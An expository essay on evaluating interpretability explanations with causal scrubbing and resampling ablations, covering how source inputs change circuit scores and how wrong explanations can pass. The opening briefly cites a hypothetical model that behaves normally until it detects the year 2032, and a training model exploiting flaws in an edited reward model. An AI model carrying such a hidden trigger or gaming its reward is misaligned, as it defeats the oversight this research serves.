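Many safety claims are about inputs that are rare or that nobody has tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe but would cause a catastrophe if it ever suggested an action leading to large-scale harm. If such suggestions are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one.

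Rare failures matter more when people use a model heavily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) says that models may receive billions of queries a day. A failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 failures per billion queries.

An input that is rare in testing may also become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If half of all inputs triggered the component in the one-in-a-million example above, the average absolute change would rise from 0.00002 to 5, even though the network stayed the same.

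People and training processes may also search for failures rather than encounter them by chance. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of researchers who edit a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values. The model in training may then find the unusual cases where the edits fail, because it can get high scores there. An average over random inputs is a poor guide to what such a search will find.

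Relying on averages can even lead researchers to discard the most important part of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center imagines a "lethality" feature that helps predict whether a model will behave catastrophically but barely helps predict its typical behaviour. A method that minimises average KL divergence may therefore ignore the feature, and a search for the smallest circuit with low average divergence could leave it out.

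Redwood Research's original post on causal scrubbing mentions failures that random sampling would miss because they are very rare or occur only on unfamiliar inputs. Redwood did not claim that the method already solves this problem, but suggested that improved versions might help to assess arguments about such failures.

One possible reply is to average a quantity that records whether the rare event occurs. Let C(M(x)) be 1 if model M behaves catastrophically on input x and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of catastrophe, so an explanation of this average would be directly relevant to safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim of inventing an algorithm to estimate this expected value from an explanation of the network. On this view, the main obstacle is that random sampling gives an estimate of zero whenever the sample contains no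 catastrophes.

Such an estimate would depend heavily on the explanation's assumptions. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each of which is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are always active together, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100, but an explanation that treated them as independent would give 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

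*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate these probabilities in small transformers. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. In its essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center reported that its approach, which models the distribution of activations layer by layer, had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

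## How the result depends on the inputs that replacements are drawn from

The average effect is taken over particular pairs of source and reference inputs, so drawing the source inputs from a different set can change it even if the network and the explanation stay the same. The choice of source inputs also determines what information the replacement removes, because any information the source and reference inputs share remains after the replacement.

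### What each kind of source tests

Suppose the reference input is the IOI sentence "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". There are several reasonable places to look for a source:

| Source input | What the replacement changes | What a small effect suggests about the unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Any text in a large dataset | Nearly everything | The network does not need it to handle this sentence at all |
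| The same template with three unrelated names | The names, and the fact that one is repeated | The network does not need it to work out which name is right |
| The same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave" | Which of the two names is repeated | The network does not need it to tell which of these two names is repeated |

An explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names could fail when replacements are drawn from random text, because random text also removes the information that a name should come next, which the explanation isn't meant to cover. When replacements are drawn from inputs with the same template, that information stays in place and the circuit can use it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore treats a circuit's accuracy under resampling as an upper bound on how well it would perform alone.

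Matched sources, as in the last row, differ from the reference input in one chosen feature, so every replacement tests that feature. Independent sources may differ in it only occasionally. Matching also keeps the replacement activations closer to the original ones. This matters because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that interaction effects grow with the distance between the two.

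However, a matched source tests only the feature the researcher thought to change. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traced some of GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI partly to the object in the sentence, such as a bone. Sources that change only the names would leave the object's influence in place.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives each input one fixed source input to draw replacements from, so that it tests everyone's circuits in the same way. Mueller and colleagues say that this source largely defines the task. In the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, some sources change the answer symbols and others change the order of the answers.

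For the benchmark's school science questions, Zhang and colleagues used source inputs that replace the answer letters with numbers but keep the question and the answers. The parts of the model that work out the science should then have similar activations on the original and source inputs, so a circuit could omit them and still score well. Such a circuit would mainly explain how the model produces the right letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind (2026)* tests the two parts of such a task separately, with one experiment in which the source has a different correct symbol and another in which it has different correct content.

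### A component that detects French

Suppose a component outside the circuit only signals whether the text is French, and a share q of the dataset is French. If the researcher draws the reference and source inputs independently, the replacement changes the signal only when exactly one of them is French. The probability of this is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Suppose also that the loss rises by 3 nats whenever the signal changes.

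| Source inputs | Pairs on which the signal changes | Average rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no French text (q = 0) | 0% | 0 |
| Independent, q = 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.006 |
| Independent, q = 0.1 | 18% | 0.54 |
| Independent, q = 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| A translation between French and English | 100% | 3 |
| Another text in the same language | 0% | 0 |

The component matters equally to the network in every row. With q at 0.001, a test of 100 independent pairs has an 82% chance of never changing the signal. Reporting results separately for French reference inputs would make the component's effect obvious, since 99.9% of their sources are not French. But the researcher would first have to suspect that language mattered.

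If the dataset is all English, a component that detects French always produces the same "not French" signal. Later layers may rely on that signal to keep the output in English, but resampling replaces it with an identical one, so the test can't show whether the network needs it. Mean ablation has the same limitation, while zero ablation might reveal the dependence.

Resampling doesn't test whether a network needs information that is the same in every input the replacements are drawn from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in a tiny transformer whose workings are known because its weights came from a program instead of from training. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input.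 A circuit can omit this connection under resampling, which leaves the position information unchanged, but needs it under zero ablation, which destroys that information.

Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this transformer. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires, each recovered that circuit perfectly.

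### One source for everything, or several

The researcher also has to decide how many source inputs to use in each run. In an example from Redwood Research, two unexplained activations feed one important node and two others feed a second. The replacements for all four could come from one source input, each pair could have its own source, or each activation could have its own. Redwood Research considers all three to be reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses.

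Drawing every replacement from the same input preserves the usual relationships among the unexplained activations, so it tests only whether they matter as a group. If each replacement comes from a different input, the ablation also tests whether those relationships matter.

For example, suppose two unexplained components add u₁ and u₂ to the output. Their variances are v₁ and v₂, and their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is c. The variance they add after replacement is

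shared source: v₁ + v₂ + 2c

separate sources: v₁ + v₂

Suppose two components add the same noise, each with variance v. Drawing both replacements from the same input preserves the total variance of 4v, but drawing them from separate inputs reduces it to 2v, so the altered network has less noise than the real one and may perform better. If the components' noise instead cancels exactly, replacements from the same input add no variance, but replacements from separate inputs add 2v, and the altered network may perform worse. Redwood Research warns about the first case in particular, because the apparent improvement can hide a useful part that the explanation has left out.

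### Features that the dataset cannot separate

Some claims can't be tested with the inputs available. Suppose an explanation says that a component encodes the exact number of words in a text. Causal scrubbing would replace its activation only with one from a text of the same length. If k texts in the dataset have that length, including the reference text, the chance of drawing the reference text is 1/k. With k = 2, half of these replacements leave the activation unchanged. With k = 1, they all do, and the explanation passes on that input whatever the component encodes. The researcher could leave such inputs out, but the explanation would remain untested on them.

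Resampling also cannot distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. If every French text has accented letters and no English text does, a component that detects French and one that detects accents will have matching signals on every input. Any replacement from this dataset changes both signals or neither. Adding French sentences without accents would help, but drawing more samples from the same dataset would not.

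Mueller and colleagues construct source questions that separate the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question from the letter beside it. Suppose the reference question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is right. In the source question, the labels are P, Q, R and S, and the second is right. If the replaced activation encodes the position of the right answer, the model should answer B, the second label in the reference question. If it encodes the letter, the model should answer Q. If both questions used the same labels, the answer would be B in either case.

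### States that the network never reaches

Resampling can also combine activations that never occur together in the intact network. Grant and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable when swapping coordinates. They also tested whether three common methods produce unnatural activations. The first shifts activations by the average difference between two classes. The second replaces them with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions to swap between inputs.

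All three produced activations that differed from natural ones. Grant and colleagues measured this with earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match another. The distance between altered and natural activations was greater than the baseline distance among natural activations. None of these experiments resampled everything outside a circuit, so they are evidence that the problem is common, but they don't measure how large it is in a circuit test.

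In a synthetic task with ten classes, training DAS to produce the right behaviour gave activations at a distance of 0.032 from natural ones. Training it instead to stay close to natural activations reduced the distance to 0.007, with accuracy of 99.9% compared with 99.7%. Methods whose activations were further from natural ones tended to be less accurate on classes they had not been trained on, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. At least in this simple setting, the unnatural activations were avoidable and reducing them seemed worthwhile.

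Another of their examples, a small network that recognises class A, shows how an unnatural combination can mislead. One of its hidden units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

where the four h values are activations in the previous layer. For inputs in class A, these activations are either (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and the unit outputs 0 both times. It also outputs 0 for every input in class B. But replacing h₂ in the first set with its value from the second gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and the unit now outputs 1.

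The network's total score for class A is 0.25 on the first natural input and 0.5 on the second, but 2 on the mixture. Half of the mixture's score comes from a unit that no natural input activates. The replacement does raise the score, but we learn little from this about how the intact network recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues also show that an unnatural activation can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Checking every context is infeasible, so they recommend reporting how far activations stray from natural ones and testing whether the result depends on context. *reward-lens (2026)*, a software library for studying reward models, automates part of this by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each component's natural activations and flagging replacements too far from the centre.

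This check is not well suited to resampling. It examines one component at a time, so it can miss impossible combinations. The library's default threshold is a distance of 2, adjusted for the spread of the activations. If that applies to the whole vector, it would also flag most natural activations, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and is about 8 for a vector of 64 numbers.

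Some evidence suggests that unnatural replacements do not always change the conclusion. In its search for backup heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* replaced activations either with real ones from other prompts or positions, or with random numbers that had the same mean and spread in each dimension. Ranking heads by their individual effects scored 0.691 with the real activations and 0.699 with the random numbers. But this experiment replaced heads one at a time, so it is weak evidence about replacing most of the network at once.

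Matched and shared sources should both reduce the number of strange combinations. With one shared source, the unexplained part is consistent with itself and mismatched only with the circuit. If every head has a separate source, nearly every pair of heads may be inconsistent. A poor score with separate sources could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the test disrupted relationships the network depends on.

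### How much published scores change

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared several ways of replacing activations. Miller and colleagues studied how a larger set of choices affects circuit scores, and identified six:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to replace
- whether to remove reference activations or restore them
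- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

The seven earlier studies they compared had all used different combinations.

They then retested the IOI circuit, drawing replacements from 100 prompts with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole heads with their means at particular token positions. Replacing edges instead gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100% when the replacements followed the circuit's token positions, even though this version matches the original hypothesis most closely. Replacing activations at every position lowered the scores.

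Resampling from the three-name prompts also gave lower scores than using their means. The difference was statistically significant for whole components (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.

Some of the variation came from details that papers might not mention. Scores rose as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the mean activations. Scores were also higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, instead of dividing one average by another. Scores varied widely between prompts too. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the calculation divides by the full model's logit difference, which can be close to zero.

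In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared three replacement values on several circuits. They used a scale where 0 is the result with everything ablated and 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly, on average, as the full model does. The table includes their results for the docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

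| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, 129 edges found automatically | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, 500 edges found automatically | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The IOI circuit seems nearly complete under mean ablation but loses about a third of its score under resampling. Resampling is not always the harsher test, though. Of the three docstring circuits in the table, the one found by hand is closest to 1 under mean ablation and furthest from 1 under resampling. This may be partly because the algorithm that found the 129-edge circuit normally uses resampling, and Zhang and colleagues chose the 500-edge circuit for passing a resampling test on separate data.

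For IOI, the mean and resampled activations came from the same kind of source: prompts with the same template and three different names. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 such prompts for the means and used one at a time for resampling. If the output depended linearly on the replaced activations, the average result over many random replacements would equal the result of inserting their mean:

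E[h(r, u')] = h(r, E[u'])

Here u' is the replacement and r is everything else that affects the output. The two scores would then be about the same. The gap of 0.31 therefore comes mainly from the network's nonlinear response to specific wrong values, which fits Li and Janson's concern about false information. Some of the gap may come from the zero point of the scale, which Zhang and colleagues calculated separately for each kind of ablation.

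*Circuit Condensation (2026)* reports even larger changes. Switching from replacements drawn from matched prompts to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of docstring circuits in two language models to 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate after a change of method generally included most of the network, which left less to replace.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the language model Pythia-410M sequences of Bs and Cs in four kinds of order and measured how the number of Bs changed its preference between two answer words. They selected heads that seemed responsible for this change, then tested this fixed set with eight combinations of replacements. The replacements included means, matched examples, one source for all the heads and a separate source for each head.

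The researchers scored how much of the change disappeared when they ablated the heads, and how closely they could reproduce it by swapping the heads' outputs between prompts with different numbers of Bs. A perfect score is 1 for both. The lowest score across the eight combinations was between 0.52 and 0.81 for removing the change and between 0.57 and 0.84 for reproducing it, depending on the order of the symbols. The heads mattered under every combination, but how much they seemed to matter depended on the method. These are only the lowest scores, so we can't tell from them whether sharing a source made a difference. The experiment also tested only the heads supposedly responsible for the change, not the claim that the rest of the network can be ignored.

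*Induction Meets Biology (2026)* compared four ways of altering a protein sequence to create source inputs for finding the circuit that recognises repeated segments in protein language models. The choice of method affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed. This suggests that researchers can sometimes agree on how a network works even if they disagree about which parts to include in the circuit.

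### Is the dependence a defect?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if an IOI circuit is supposed to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if that can be assumed. On this view, a circuit has no single correct score, so two different scores need not conflict. The French example supports this, because replacements from independent sources measure how much the signal matters on typical pairs of inputs, while replacements from translations measure how much it matters when the language changes.

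This cannot justify all of the variation, though. Using more prompts to estimate a mean does not change the task, and neither does the order in which a researcher averages and divides. If such details change the score substantially, that is a weakness of the measurement. Even a legitimate difference becomes a problem when researchers compare scores from different tests as if they measured the same thing. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

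How much the disagreement matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims only that a circuit distinguishes two names can choose sources that differ in the names, preferably before seeing the scores. But someone who claims that the unexplained part is inert needs a good score with every allowed choice of sources. For the IOI circuit, the score of 0.644 under resampling is evidence that the other heads are not inert on these prompts, despite the score of 0.956 under mean ablation.

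## How an incorrect explanation can pass

An incorrect explanation can get a perfect score on a resampling test, even with unlimited samples and a sensible choice of source inputs. The clearest examples come from Scheurer and colleagues' artificial networks and from Redwood Research's original account of causal scrubbing. The test misses the mistake for a different reason in each example, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

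Causal scrubbing does catch many mistakes. Scheurer and colleagues tested it on a network that adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. They tried 24 explanations, one for each possible order of the digits. The correct order gave an error of about zero, and so did the one that swaps x₀ and x₁, which leaves every partial sum the same. The other orders gave larger errors, which grew as the explanation got more partial sums wrong.

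### Gains on some inputs, losses on others

In Scheurer and colleagues' simplest example of an incorrect explanation that passes, each input is a pair of bits, and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network returns the first bit, but the explanation is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which makes the output random too.

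| Input | Label | Network's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation is badly wrong, since the network never uses the second bit. But scrubbing lowers the loss on two of the inputs by as much as it raises it on the other two, so the average loss stays at 0.5.

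A researcher should be suspicious of this result because the network does no better than chance. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero. Scheurer and colleagues count the result as 100% because the scrubbed loss equals the original. An explanation in which no part of the network matters would get the same score.

The other example involves a network that performs much better than chance. The input is a list of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the list. The network adds the numbers correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The explanation leaves out the last number, and the test replaces it with the last number from a random list.

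| Last number | Replacement | Share of trials | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |

The average error is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before. Shuffling the labels gives an error of 6, so loss recovered is 100%, even though the network uses the last number.

Using squared error as the loss would have exposed this mistake. The squared error is 4 for the original network, but after scrubbing it averages 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, because squaring makes an error that grows from 2 to 4 count for more than one that shrinks from 2 to 0. Squaring would not help with the XOR network, where every error is 0 or 1 and so stays the same when squared.

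Scheurer and colleagues observe that cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because scrubbing then has more room to improve it. It is possible to say how much room there is. If the loss is never negative, a replacement cannot lower the loss on an input by more than the loss that was already there. The average gain is therefore at most the network's original average loss, L. The average absolute change is the harm plus the gain, and the change in average loss is the harm minus the gain, so

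E|D| = E[D] + 2 × (average gain) ≤ E[D] + 2L

Cancellation between inputs is a negligible problem for a network that does its task almost perfectly. Redwood Research's parenthesis checker had a loss of only 0.0003 nats, so cancellation could have hidden an average absolute change of at most 0.0006 nats. Cancellation is potentially a serious problem for a language model on ordinary text, where a loss of 3 nats per token would allow a hidden change of up to 6 nats.

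### An explanation that supplies the answer

In causal scrubbing, the explanation determines which source inputs are acceptable. If the explanation contains information that the network lacks, the choice of inputs can pass that information to the scrubbed network.

In Redwood Research's example, the network receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network has no idea how to compute. Half the inputs are marked EASY and half HARD, and the mark determines the score:

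| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A guess is right half the time, so guessing scores an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in EASY mode and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 in HARD mode. The network's best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which averages 0.25 across the two modes.

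The explanation is right that the network guesses in EASY mode, but wrong that it gives the right answer in HARD mode. To test the explanation, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the explanation predicts the same output. Suppose the reference input is HARD and its right answer is 1. The replacement can be either a HARD input whose right answer is 1 or an EASY input on which the network guesses 1, and the two kinds are equally common.

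| Reference input | Average score with an EASY source | Average score with a HARD source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 (the same guess) | 0 ("I don't know") | 0.25 |
| HARD | 10 (the right answer) | 0 ("I don't know") | 5 |

The scrubbed network averages (0.25 + 5) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real network's score. It gets half the HARD questions right even though it can't compute hashes, because the test computed the right answer and then selected an EASY input on which the network happened to guess that answer.

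Redwood Research judges an explanation by how far the scrubbed average is from the real one, in either direction, so a score of 2.625 would look wrong by itself. But the surplus can cancel out an omission. If the same explanation also left out another part of the network that contributes 2.375 points on average, the score would fall back to 0.25 and both mistakes would go unnoticed.

A more direct check would compare the explanation's predicted output with the network's actual output. The two outputs disagree on every HARD input. Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs are interchangeable, so it does not make this comparison.

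### Noise that shrinks when the test splits it

Taking noise from separate inputs can reduce the total noise and improve the score, as in the earlier example of two components that add the same noise. An explanation that splits a single noise term into pieces can have the same effect, because the test takes each piece from a different input.

Redwood Research discusses this in connection with networks that represent several features in one neuron. For example, suppose a neuron computes

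(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂

and the network needs only the two squares. The last term is interference between the features. A reasonable explanation says that the squares do the work and the interference is noise. Scrubbing then takes the interference from a random input, which moves the errors to different examples but keeps their average size about the same. Redwood Research adds that this works only if the interference really is unstructured. If another part of the network compensates for it, the explanation has to include that too.

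Someone could also write the interference n as k equal pieces of n/k. The network's output is the same, so causal scrubbing allows the rewrite. If n has variance v and each piece comes from its own source, the total variance after replacement is

k × v/k² = v/k

Two pieces halve the noise. With a very large number of pieces almost none is left, and resampling has turned into mean ablation.

Such an improvement can hide a real omission. Suppose a network outputs s + u + n, where the label is s + u, the useful term u has a variance of 0.25 and the noise n has a variance of 1. All three are independent. The network's mean squared error is 1. An explanation leaves out u and splits n into two halves:

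| Source of error | Before scrubbing | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| n | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The explanation gets a perfect score because the harm from losing u exactly matches the benefit from splitting n.

Redwood Research found something similar with its parenthesis checker. An early version of the claim about the depth head recovered 77% of the loss. Under this claim, the head's input at each position should be interchangeable with its input on any other string that has the same nesting test result at that position. Some of the replacements passed the test but contained signs of an unbalanced string, to which this head is especially sensitive.

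The researchers then made the claim more specific by splitting the input at each position into parts. With two parts, each taken from a separate string, the score rose to 81%, and with four it rose to 84%. More specific claims normally lower the score, but here the extra sources diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. The researchers judged the improvement illegitimate because the more specific claims also implied that all the parts could come from the same string, and that test had scored 77%.

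### Leaving out the parts that hold a rule back

A network may follow a rule that usually works and have other parts that suppress the rule when it fails. On inputs where the rule works, the suppression only makes the answer worse. An explanation tested on those inputs can omit the suppression and make the rule seem more effective than it is. Redwood Research gives the example of the Negative Name Mover Heads in indirect object identification (IOI).

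In a simplified version, the copying heads add 4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the suppressing heads subtract 1, and some other helpful heads add 1. If the replacement activations come from a sentence about Alice and Bob, the replaced heads raise or lower the logits of "Alice" and "Bob" instead and no longer affect the choice between Mary and John.

| Left out of the explanation | Logit difference |
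|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The other helpful heads | 3 |
| The suppressing heads | 5 |
| Both groups | 4 |

An explanation that names only the copying heads passes because the effects of the two parts it omits offset each other. A researcher who believed it would conclude that copying is enough to produce the observed confidence and would have no reason to look further. The omissions could matter on other sentences, for instance if copying favoured the wrong name and the network relied on suppression to avoid predicting it.

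Unlike in the XOR example, the offset here happens within each sentence. If the two groups are always equally strong, the logit difference is the same before and after replacement on every input, so looking at individual examples would not reveal the mistake.

### A correct description of the wrong algorithm

Scheurer and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, for digits from 1 to 9. Their explanation was that it decides whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

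The explanation is strictly correct, because it says what this part of the network computes and makes no claim about how. But Scheurer and colleagues found that people easily overlook this distinction when there is an obvious way to compute something. The two methods can also give different answers outside the dataset. If x₀ is 2 and x₁ is −1, x₀ is greater than x₁, but 1/x₀ is not less than 1/x₁. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious algorithm that fits it.

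A more detailed explanation can reduce the problem. If a researcher says only that some component sorts a list, causal scrubbing cannot show which sorting method it uses. One of causal scrubbing's developers pointed out in a comment that the test would detect the error if the researcher matched each step of one sorting algorithm to a separate component and the network actually used another. But the test can check only the details that the explanation specifies, and adding detail can't separate features that always occur together in the data.

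Because researchers can rewrite the graph, an explanation can be accurate and contain nothing about the network. Redwood Research gives the extreme case of a network whose loss is always zero. Researchers could replace the entire network and its loss with a function that always outputs zero, and then explain that function accurately. Redwood Research accepts this because it intended the method to check whether an explanation is faithful, and left researchers to judge whether the explanation is worth having.

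### Comparing losses or comparing outputs

Several readers, including the commenter who contrasted sin(x) with cos(x), proposed avoiding cancellation by comparing the scrubbed output with the original output on each example, then averaging the results. For language models, the comparison could use KL divergence. For other networks, one suggestion was to keep the original loss function but use the intact network's outputs as the labels.

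This would catch both of Scheurer and colleagues' cancellation examples. A correct explanation would score 0, while the average difference in output is 0.5 for the XOR network and 1 for the network that adds 2. It would also catch the false explanation of the guessing game, where half the outputs change between an answer and "I don't know".

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual samples, and report that researchers at Redwood Research had started to do so. Checking individual losses is enough for these examples, but it is slightly weaker than comparing outputs. If a replacement changes an answer from 2 too high to 2 too low, the output moves by 4 but the absolute error stays the same.

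Even dividing the data into groups can reveal differences that an overall average hides. Miller and colleagues found that when John gives the drink, the IOI circuit scores systematically higher on sentences that begin "John and Mary" than on those that begin "Mary and John".

In the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' post, one reply warned that cancellation could still occur with KL divergence because the cause is averaging. This is wrong about cancellation between inputs, because KL divergence is never negative. It is right that some kinds of cancellation would survive. One of the authors of causal scrubbing gave the example

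f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

where three components each compute sin(x) and one of them works against the others. An explanation that names a single component predicts the output perfectly on every input but misses the other two. Those two cancel, so a test that uses one source for both finds no difference at all.

Comparing outputs does not solve the problem with split noise either. In the example with s, u and n, the false explanation produces a mean squared change in the output of 2, with 0.5 from u and 1.5 from n. A correct explanation that keeps s and u and resamples n as a whole also gives 2, so the two explanations score the same.

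The main objection to comparing outputs is that it can make a good explanation look bad. In this example, the good explanation leaves the average loss unchanged and omits only noise, yet its output is further from the network's output than the label is. Defenders of average loss also want to be able to leave out a rule that is active on some inputs but doesn't affect average performance. They may want to understand why a model does well on one dataset so that they can predict whether it will do well on another, and they doubt that explaining noise would help.

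One critic replied that if the omitted part changes the output, the explanation is inadequate and the score should reflect that. Otherwise, researchers could propose all sorts of spurious explanations and dismiss the discrepancies as small random fluctuations. For example, suppose researchers claim that a network uses only the sign of an activation, but doubling the activation changes the outputs while leaving the average loss the same. The network must then be using the activation's size for something.

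The critic also argued that apparent noise can matter on other data. A leftover memorised circuit might do no net harm on the original dataset but ruin performance on a new one, and a rule that barely helps on the original might be essential elsewhere. For example, suppose a component lowers the loss by 1 nat on 5% of inputs and raises it by 1 nat on another 5%, so its average effect is zero. On a new dataset that contains none of the inputs it helps and is 60% inputs it harms, the component raises the average loss by 0.6 nats.

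Both sides want to predict how a model will behave on new data, and for that purpose the critic seems to have the better argument. A researcher can safely ignore random differences in output, but an unchanged average loss is not evidence that the differences are random. The defenders are right that average loss measures something meaningful and that people rarely care about distance from the original output for its own sake. The reply about sin(x) ends by advising that a circuit which does well on one measure and badly on all the others has probably been overfitted to that measure, and both sides could probably accept this.

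Some evidence suggests that supposed noise can have important effects. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes when closing brackets. Many attention heads and neurons make predictions independently. Some reliably promote the right answer, while others introduce noise by promoting wrong ones. The model makes a mistake when the unreliable components dominate. Strengthening the reliable components substantially improved performance. An explanation that covered only the reliable components could describe how the model closes brackets correctly, but it would omit the components that cause its mistakes.

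### Circuits that match successes but not mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues divided prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. If the circuit gives the correct answer when the model is wrong, that counts as a mismatch.

When Zhang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names on IOI, GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, along with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep.

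| Circuit | Agreement when GPT-2 is right (mean ablation) | Agreement when it is wrong (mean ablation) | When right (resampling) | When wrong (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

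Only one of these eight results is better than tossing a coin, which would reproduce half of the mistakes. Overall agreement can still be high because mistakes are rare. The circuit found by hand agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts under mean ablation. A system that always chose the right name would agree on 99.1% but reproduce none of the mistakes.

Comparing outputs prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but the average difference can still be small when a circuit and the full model differ greatly on a small group of inputs. All three automated methods looked for circuits with a low KL divergence from the full model's output, without using the correct answers, yet the circuits they found mostly failed to reproduce the model's mistakes. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts available for finding the circuits were ones the model got wrong, so they contributed little to the average.

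Giving mistakes more weight helped somewhat. In a further experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues made mistakes count for half of the total divergence. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A circuit can also miss common behavior. Google's Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the examples the researchers used to find a circuit for hard science questions. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its mistakes.

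Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when the margin between answers is narrow, so even a small discrepancy in the circuit can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that had similarly narrow margins. With this matching, agreement on correct answers for one circuit in Llama 3.1 dropped from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes. The original gap for that circuit therefore seems to have come from the difference in margins. In the IOI circuits, a gap remained after matching.

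A small gap can also be a bad sign. On the docstring task, switching from mean ablation to resampling narrowed the gap for the circuit found by hand from 41 percentage points to 8, mostly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Agreement on mistakes rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

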